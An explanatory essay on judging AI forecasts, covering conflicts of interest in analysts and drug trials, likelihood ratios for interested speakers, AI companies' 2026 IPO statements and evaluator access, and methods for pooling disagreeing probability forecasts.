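In fields where many forecasts or results can be compared, researchers have measured the effect of having something to gain. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied analysts at banks that had recently sold a company's shares to the public. The shares these analysts recommended did worse than the "buy" recommendations of analysts at other firms, before the recommendation, on the day it was made, and afterwards. Investors allowed for only some of the bias.

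Conflicts of interest also affected the milder ratings. CXO Advisory, a website that summarises investment research, describes a comparison in which shares rated "hold" by conflicted analysts fell far behind the market, while those rated "hold" by independent analysts slightly beat it. The conflicted analysts were also slow to downgrade. An investor would have done well to treat their "hold" as "sell". Similarly, a company's lukewarm description of its own product may be a worse sign than it sounds.

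Medicine has the most data, because most published trials state who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by the manufacturer with other studies. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturer-funded studies would.

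They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Lundh and colleagues rate that evidence as low-quality. Their conclusions matched their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did.

Maker-funded studies were about as sound as the others on most of the usual checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so careless methods don't explain the difference. But a company can choose a weak rival drug for the comparison, or give too low a dose of a good one, and then run the trial properly. Likewise, a forecaster can choose a convenient measure, such as lines of code instead of finished software, and then do the arithmetic correctly.

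Another possible explanation is that companies pay for trials of better drugs. Trials that compare two statins, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol, can test this, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that among trials paid for by industry, the odds of a significant result in favour of the tested drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker had paid (confidence interval about 4 to 93). If a drug would otherwise win 20% of the time, it would win 83% of the time at those odds, with a range of 52% to 96%.

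The effect is smaller among highly cited clinical trials. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. Both figures are high, perhaps because researchers rarely cite trials of drugs that fail.

The bias can even run the other way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers experiments on animals. A company needs to know whether its drug works before it spends heavily on human trials, whereas a university researcher may need a striking result to publish. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. The industry-funded studies drew favourable conclusions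 more often despite reporting smaller effects, so it helps to read a forecaster's numbers before the summary.

These comparisons hold only in part for AI. Banks that sell shares almost always gain from a higher price and drug makers from a favourable trial, so researchers knew in advance which direction of bias to look for. The comparison with share analysts is closest for claims about how much AI companies will earn, and much weaker for claims about jobs, where a high figure could help or hurt the forecaster. Since Michaely and Womack wrote, US regulators have also separated analysts from the bankers who win share-selling business, so a bank's research today may be less biased than it was in the 1990s.

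On the other hand, a drug trial has a written plan, a comparison group and a regulator who may ask for the data, while most forecasts by executives have none of these. If a stake in the outcome changes results that much under those rules, it could easily change a number given in an interview by more.

### How much a claim from an interested speaker should count

A *likelihood ratio* shows how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then hears an executive make it. The executive would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false, because he profits either way. Out of 100 claims like this:

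1. 20 are true, and he makes 18 of them (0.9 × 20).
2. 80 are false, and he makes 48 of them (0.6 × 80).
3. He therefore makes 66 claims, of which 18 are true, or 27%.

The likelihood ratio is 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so his statement raises the probability from 20% to 27%. For a speaker who would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, the ratio is 4. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. She would make 16 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones, so her statement raises the probability to 50%.

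The table adds an insider with private data and an outsider who has neither a stake nor much information. It also covers the case where the speaker had an obvious chance to make the claim and didn't. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Speaker | Makes the claim if true | Makes it if false | Probability after the claim | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive with a stake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
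| Informed speaker with little stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Insider with a stake and private data | 0.95 | 0.4 | 37% | 2% |
| Outsider with no stake and little information | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% | 17% |

The insider's claim is stronger evidence than the disinterested outsider's. Both are equally likely to make the claim if it is false, but the insider is almost twice as likely to make it if it is true. Anthropic's staff may exaggerate, but they also have more evidence, because they work with models that nobody outside has seen.

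When a speaker stands to gain from making a claim, his silence can be stronger evidence than the claim itself. The executive's claim changes the probability by 7 points, while his silence changes it by 14. If an AI company that was trying to sell shares stopped claiming that its models speed up research, its silence would be stronger evidence than its earlier claims were.

When a forecaster stands to gain from a claim, the claim is weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. It would be evidence for the opposite only if the forecaster were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. It is therefore a mistake to treat an AI company's prediction that AI will eliminate jobs as evidence that it won't.

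The two probabilities are hard to choose, but the drug trials give a rough idea of realistic values. Suppose half of all tested drugs work, and that independent trials are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, a ratio of 4. Half of these trials are then favourable. Suppose also that maker-funded trials are favourable 1.27 times as often and, pessimistically, that the whole excess comes from drugs that don't work. Maker-funded trials are then favourable for 47% of those drugs, and the ratio falls to 1.7. A favourable maker-funded trial still raises the chance that a drug works from 50% to 63%, compared with 80% for a favourable independent trial.

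### Why Altman and Amodei softened their warnings

In May 2026 both men appeared to take back their warnings about jobs. Rogelberg reports that Altman called himself "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs "by now". Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will grow to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. Their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and OpenAI filed its own the same month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

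The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* suggests that the change was self-interested, saying it came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs" (initial public offerings, or first sales of shares to the public). A company about to sell shares to millions of people has good reason not to tell them that it will put them out of work.

The other reading is that the two men followed the data. Unemployment had stayed low, and the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. McCrory works for Anthropic too, but later official figures are consistent with his view. PBS News' *U.S. continues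 to generate jobs, yet inflation is eroding Americans' spending power* (2026) reports that employers added 165,000 jobs in October.

The timing is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks, because AI companies are nearly always raising money. In September 2025 Amodei said that AI was likely enough to take over jobs that Anthropic felt "a need to warn the world", according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns That AI Will 'Likely' Replace Jobs*. Anthropic had raised $13 billion earlier that month. The company therefore raised money both while Amodei was warning about jobs and after he had softened the warning.

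Anthropic also kept warning about job losses. In the same week as Altman's interview, its co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. In June, days or weeks after filing for a share sale, Anthropic published *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which set out how governments could detect and respond to AI-driven disruption of the labour market. It is unlikely to have done so if it wanted investors to forget about job losses.

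The second reading also has gaps. Altman's remark was about entry-level office jobs, but in the payroll data young workers in exposed occupations had fallen further behind over the previous year. Low unemployment after one year is also weak evidence against a forecast that runs for up to five. Altman allowed for this, since he was wrong about what would happen "by now" and added that the risk might still materialise.

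Amodei's new version isn't a retraction either. He changed his emphasis from automation to demand. If each person produces ten times as much, nobody has to lose a job as long as customers also buy ten times as much, but if they buy only four times as much, firms need 40% of their staff. The remark Rogelberg quotes includes no evidence about how much demand would grow.

Self-interest and the data probably both influenced what Amodei said in May 2026, and a reader doesn't have to work out how much each contributed. Either could have led him to say the same thing, so his words should hardly change anyone's forecast. The employment figures, which are public, deserve the weight instead. If he went back to predicting 10–20% unemployment after the share sale, with the labour market unchanged, self-interest would become a much more plausible explanation for what he said in May. On the day of the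 listing he still named economic disruption among the risks of AI, but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

### Statements that seem to cost the speaker something

People usually trust a statement more if it hurts the person who makes it. The head of an AI company, for example, would be unlikely to say that its agents were improving more slowly than he had hoped unless it was true. If the chance of him saying so is 30% when it is true and 3% when it is false, a reader who had thought the claim 20% likely would raise that to 71% after hearing him say it.

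It can be hard to tell whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, writing that an extra year or two spent on safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as Moran reports. A slowdown would delay Anthropic's own products. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and says the company had been struggling against OpenAI that summer. Slowing down hurts a company less if its rivals slow down too, and a general slowdown can help a company that has fallen behind.

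The call could still be sincere. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had earlier said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. Someone who believed that would also ask everyone to slow down together. Because both a sincere and a calculating company could make the same request, the call is only modest evidence that Anthropic considers AI dangerous.

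Anthropic has taken on some real risks by speaking out. It acknowledges in its prospectus that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and lost government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that cites Politico. A company that was only making a show of concern would try to avoid such risks.

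A company's actions are easier to judge than its appeals. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, and that Altman signalled the company would not go ahead with its listing while safety risks were mounting. Both decisions delay income. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Readers can test that promise the next time a rival releases a model that Anthropic could match only by rushing.

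### What AI companies spend

A company's spending is another way to check whether its executives believe what they say. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. One set of contracts with the computing company SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's total revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Moran puts at $33.2 billion. If demand for AI stopped growing, such commitments could ruin the company.

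Its leaders must therefore expect much more demand. But they would need the same chips whether AI replaced office workers or helped them do ten times as much, so the spending can't support a forecast of job losses over one of higher output.

The money also comes largely from investors, who bear much of the loss if the forecast fails. Thezvi notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still held about $131 billion of it. A company that has already signed such contracts needs investors to keep believing in fast growth, so spending that shows conviction one year also increases the company's stake in having its forecast believed the next year.

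### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus deserves more trust than an interview, because investors who lose money can sue the company if its prospectus misstated or left out an important fact. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%, describe risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, or at most 15%.

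The law gives a company a reason to list too many risks. It may be sued for leaving out a danger that later materialises, but it loses almost nothing by including one that never does. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. So when Anthropic writes that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", investors learn that its lawyers considered the danger worth mentioning, but not whether Anthropic puts it at 1% or 20%.

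The same goes for jobs. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic as saying that AI "may come with economic disruption", similar to that from previous technologies "but greater in magnitude". That statement is too vague to sue over, but it counts against the idea that Anthropic dropped its concern about work to please investors, since the company could have said that AI would create as many jobs as it removed.

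Definite statements are more useful. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic says that its models already contribute to its own research and that AI could therefore progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that self-improvement, which the company calls "closing the loop", is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company would be taking a legal risk if it told investors this while privately expecting AI to contribute little to research, but it could believe the claim and still be wrong.

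Thezvi also thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, fear of lawsuits led the company to list many risks, and the wish to reassure investors led it to describe them in mild language.

Liability can also keep good news out of a prospectus. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argues that companies find it too costly to put some favourable inside information in documents that investors can sue over, and that analysts at banks with conflicts of interest used to pass it on. On his account, their connections made these analysts useful. His argument and Michaely and Womack's finding can both be partly right, since an analyst may know more than others and also exaggerate. A bold revenue forecast that appears in an underwriter's research but not in the prospectus could therefore be inside knowledge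 or salesmanship, and only examining the method can help to tell which.

### Evaluators that depend on access

Outside evaluators have stakes of their own. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to ETV Bharat. METR's website labels 19 of its 22 risk assessments "Partnership", meaning the company took part. The other three all concern Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. To examine an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI, METR needs the company's permission, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse next time.

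METR also stood to gain influence. ETV Bharat reports that in September, while METR was assessing Anthropic, Amodei published an essay naming METR as a suitable organisation to place evaluators permanently inside AI companies.

It is less clear which finding these stakes would favour. Two weeks before the share sale, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Investors might welcome that as a sign that the company was pulling ahead, and donors who worry about AI might give more because of it. But it might also prompt regulators to step in, which Anthropic wouldn't want. METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report and disclosed how heavily the company had redacted METR's own report, both of which an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

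METR has also published results that suit neither AI companies nor people who expect fast progress, such as the early trial in which AI slowed developers down. That is some evidence that it reports what it finds. But outsiders don't know which assessments companies turned down, so a selective record would be harder to spot. Access that a company can't withdraw, for instance because a law requires it, would remove much of the doubt.

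### A checklist

These five questions help to decide how far a stake should reduce the weight of a forecast:

1. Has the forecaster disclosed the stake? Anthropic has to list its main contracts and risks in its prospectus, but a consultancy rarely says which of its clients sell AI.
2. Has the forecaster published the method? Readers can replace an assumption in Goldman's estimate and calculate their own figure, so the bank's interests matter less. They can't do that with Amodei's claim about half of entry-level jobs, which came with reasons but no calculation.
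3. What data does the forecaster have that others lack? Anthropic can see how firms use Claude, which is a reason to listen to it about automation. It has no such advantage in predicting how many new jobs other industries will create.
4. Has someone with a different stake checked the claim? A second AI company agreeing that AI speeds up research is a weak check. METR's review of Anthropic's private data is a better one, though the redactions limit it.
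5. What does the forecaster lose by being wrong? Gary Marcus doesn't think there is "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections, and thezvi replied that he would take a bet at odds to match. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance should be glad to offer 50 to 1 against it. A forecaster who won't offer anything close to that may be less certain than he sounds, although people also have other reasons not to gamble.

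## Combine forecasts that disagree

After restating and checking several forecasts, a reader may still have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 70%. Averaging them makes sense only if they are for the same event, and the average adds little if they all rest on the same data.

### Remove conditions and match the events

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance therefore doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

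The 40% is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. If it does arrive by then, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 50%, 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two numbers gives overall chances for 2050 of 48%, 24% and 36%, and the median of those is 36%.

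For other conditions, the reader has to supply numbers. For example, before pooling Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast with one that allows for a deliberate slowdown, the reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and adjust for it, as in the earlier comparison with Metaculus.

Forecasts of different events shouldn't be averaged, but one can set a minimum or maximum for another. An AI that builds its successor with no human involvement must also be able to write the code. Clark's 60% chance of such an AI by the end of 2028 therefore implies at least a 60% chance of an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding, by then. Halstead's August forecast gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, a year later, so Clark expected much faster progress even though both men said 60%.

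### Choose how to average

For forecasts of 10%, 30% and 70%, the mean is 37% and the median is 30%. Many forecasters prefer the *geometric mean of odds*, which takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p). This gives 0.11, 0.43 and 2.33.
2. Multiply the odds and take the cube root, since there are three forecasts. The result is 0.48.
3. Convert back to a probability. 0.48 ÷ 1.48 is 32%.

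The methods differ more when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 70% | 37% | 30% | 32% |
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.01%, 50%, 50% | 33% | 50% | 4.4% |

In the last row, one very confident forecaster pulls the geometric mean of odds down to 4.4%. That is reasonable if she has strong evidence that the event won't happen, but not if she typed a tiny number without much thought. The median is safer when some forecasts may be careless.

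The mean is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge". A claim might have a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

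Tammet and colleagues also prove that for any two forecasts, their mean and the geometric mean of their odds fall on the same side of 50%. Either works for judging whether an event is more likely than not, but the choice can matter a lot to someone who would act on a 5% risk.

### What studies of pooling have found

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains that forecasters make partly independent errors, so averaging their forecasts cancels errors while keeping the information they share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* measures the benefit on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend. When there is a measured trend, it's therefore worth including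 an extension of it as a separate forecast.

Averaging can also make a good forecast worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models and people could predict the success of new ventures. Some forecasters were far better than others, and combining their forecasts rarely beat the best forecaster alone.

That is an argument for giving more weight to people with good records, but identifying them takes a long record. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, warn that measuring someone's skill at giving probabilities to events takes many more test questions than measuring their skill at estimating quantities. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts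 in the next. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on risks up to 2100. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead may therefore be a poor guide to who is right about 2050.

Hanea and colleagues tried weighting people's forecasts by other signs of quality, such as the reasons they gave and their openness to changing their minds. Most of these methods beat both the simple average and the median, though most performed about as well as each other. A sensible default for AI is to drop forecasts that have no method and weight the rest equally.

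Researchers also often push a pooled forecast away from 50%, which they call *extremising*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin example. Two experts know nothing about how biased a coin is. Each sees it land heads once and gives a 2/3 chance of heads on tomorrow's flip. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 3/4, but any average of their forecasts is still 2/3. One remedy is to raise the pooled odds to a power above 1. A power of 1.5 turns 70% into 78% and 30% into 22%.

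*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model, extremising an average forecast slightly (moving it closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer) is more likely to help than to hurt. The right amount depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. People who forecast AI tend to read the same reports, so their average forecast probably needs little.

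Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. It should move away from what the forecasters would have believed without their evidence, which isn't always 50%. If they would have given a milestone a 5% chance, and separate evidence led each of them to 30%, the combined forecast should be above 30%, but pushing it away from 50% lowers it to 22%.

### Count shared evidence once

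Five forecasts can contain little more information than one if their errors are strongly correlated. If n forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Five forecasts are therefore equivalent to 2.8 independent ones when the correlation is 0.2, and to 1.2 when it is 0.8.

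METR's time-horizon chart is the input that forecasts of automated research most often share. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and Naam notes that other famous charts of a fast take-off often use the same data. After METR revised its measurements, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and gave the switch to the new version as one of its reasons.

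Noise in the chart affects every forecast that uses it. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, a forecast that started from this one model could shift by 15 months. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

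Several checks help to find shared inputs:

- Follow each number back to its data. Two articles may cite different forecasters who both used the same chart.
- Compare the names of the writers and of the people they thank.
- Look at when the forecasts changed. If several dates jump within days of one report, they probably all depend on it.
- Ask which forecasts would have to change if a particular dataset turned out to be wrong.

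It then helps to average within each group of related forecasts before averaging the groups. Suppose three forecasts that use METR's chart give 65%, 70% and 75%, one from an economic model gives 30%, and one from company usage data gives 40%. The plain mean of all five is 56%. Averaging the three related forecasts into a single 70% first lowers the mean to 47%.

A pooled forecast can also change when nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that the whole change may come from different people taking part. To avoid this, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both its 2025 and 2026 surveys on AI's impact.

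### When the forecasts assume different worlds

One forecaster may expect an intelligence explosion while another expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. They disagree about how the world works, so averaging their forecasts can seem meaningless. If one says 2028 and the other 2060, the average is 2044, a year that neither expects.

This is a good objection to averaging dates, but not to averaging probabilities. The two forecasts are like the two Cambridges, because at most one of the models is right and the reader doesn't know which. Suppose the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 is 70% under the fast model and 5% under the slow one, and the reader thinks the fast model is 40% likely to be right. The overall chance is then 31% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5%). This number doesn't assume that AI will progress at a speed between the two models. An insurer averages in the same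 way when it sets a premium for a driver who may be careful or reckless.

The objection is still partly right. The 40% doesn't come from a formula, and both models could be wrong, so a careful reader reserves some probability for a third possibility. The 31% also doesn't show how different the two futures are, which is a reason to record both models next to it.

The range of experts' median dates captures only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

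### Decide in advance what would change the estimate

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3.1 hours. An optimist could call that result proof of acceleration and a sceptic could call it noise, unless both had written down beforehand what such a result would mean.

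The table gives indicators for the next twelve months. Its probabilities are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own. On labour, the fast view is that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by 2030, and the slow view is that it will mostly change people's duties. On research, the fast view is that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2028, and the slow view is that it won't arrive before 2035.

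| Reading by December 2027 | Chance if the fast view is right | Chance if the slow view is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour** | | |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs reaches 25% (19% in June 2026) | 60% | 20% |
| Job cuts that employers attribute to AI are at least double the 2026 total | 60% | 25% |
| US unemployment reaches 5% | 35% | 20% |
| **Research** | | |
| OpenAI's agents succeed at 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks (35% in October 2026) | 70% | 25% |
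| METR repeats its assessment and finds that Anthropic's progress is at least three times as fast as before | 50% | 10% |
| Each ECI point raises research effort by 15% (about 9% in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) | 50% | 10% |

Unemployment is the weakest of these indicators because a recession could push it to 5% whichever view is right. The most useful readings are likely under one view and unlikely under the other.

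The reader who gives the fast view of research a 40% chance starts with odds of 0.67. If OpenAI's agents reach 70%, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 (0.70 ÷ 0.25), which raises the odds to 1.87 and the probability of the fast view to 65%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.4 (0.30 ÷ 0.75) and the probability falls to 21%. With the same 70% and 5% chances as before, the probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 rises from 31% to 47% if the agents reach 70%, or falls to 19% if they don't.

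Multiplying by a second ratio would be correct only if the two readings were independent given whichever view is right. One very strong new model could raise both OpenAI's success rate and Anthropic's pace, so a second hit should count for less than its full ratio. It also helps to decide in advance what to do if a company stops publishing a figure or changes the calculation.

### Why early dates can matter more than the median

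The philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could at least double the pace of science or take over the world. But he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months, and that governments should hedge against an early arrival. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that a single date is not enough for planning, because even people who expect AI to transform the world soon give much later dates a significant probability.

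Suppose a government can spend $2 billion now on a scheme that would prevent $50 billion of harm if AI displaced many office workers before 2030, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of that displacement is above 4% (2 ÷ 50). If two advisers both put the chance at 10%, both should support the scheme, even though one's median date for the displacement is 2035 and the other's is 2045.

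The pooling method could affect the decision, though. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The mean, 5.5%, supports the scheme, but the geometric mean of odds, 3.2%, does not. When the decision depends on the formula, the government should find out what the expert who said 10% knows before choosing which formula to use.

Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This is a reason to prefer measures a government can easily reverse, such as collecting better data on hiring. Other decisions depend more on forecasts for later dates. A student choosing a three-year accounting course, for instance, needs to know how likely accounting work is to last into the 2040s, and a 10% chance of mass displacement before 2030 is only a small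 part of that estimate.
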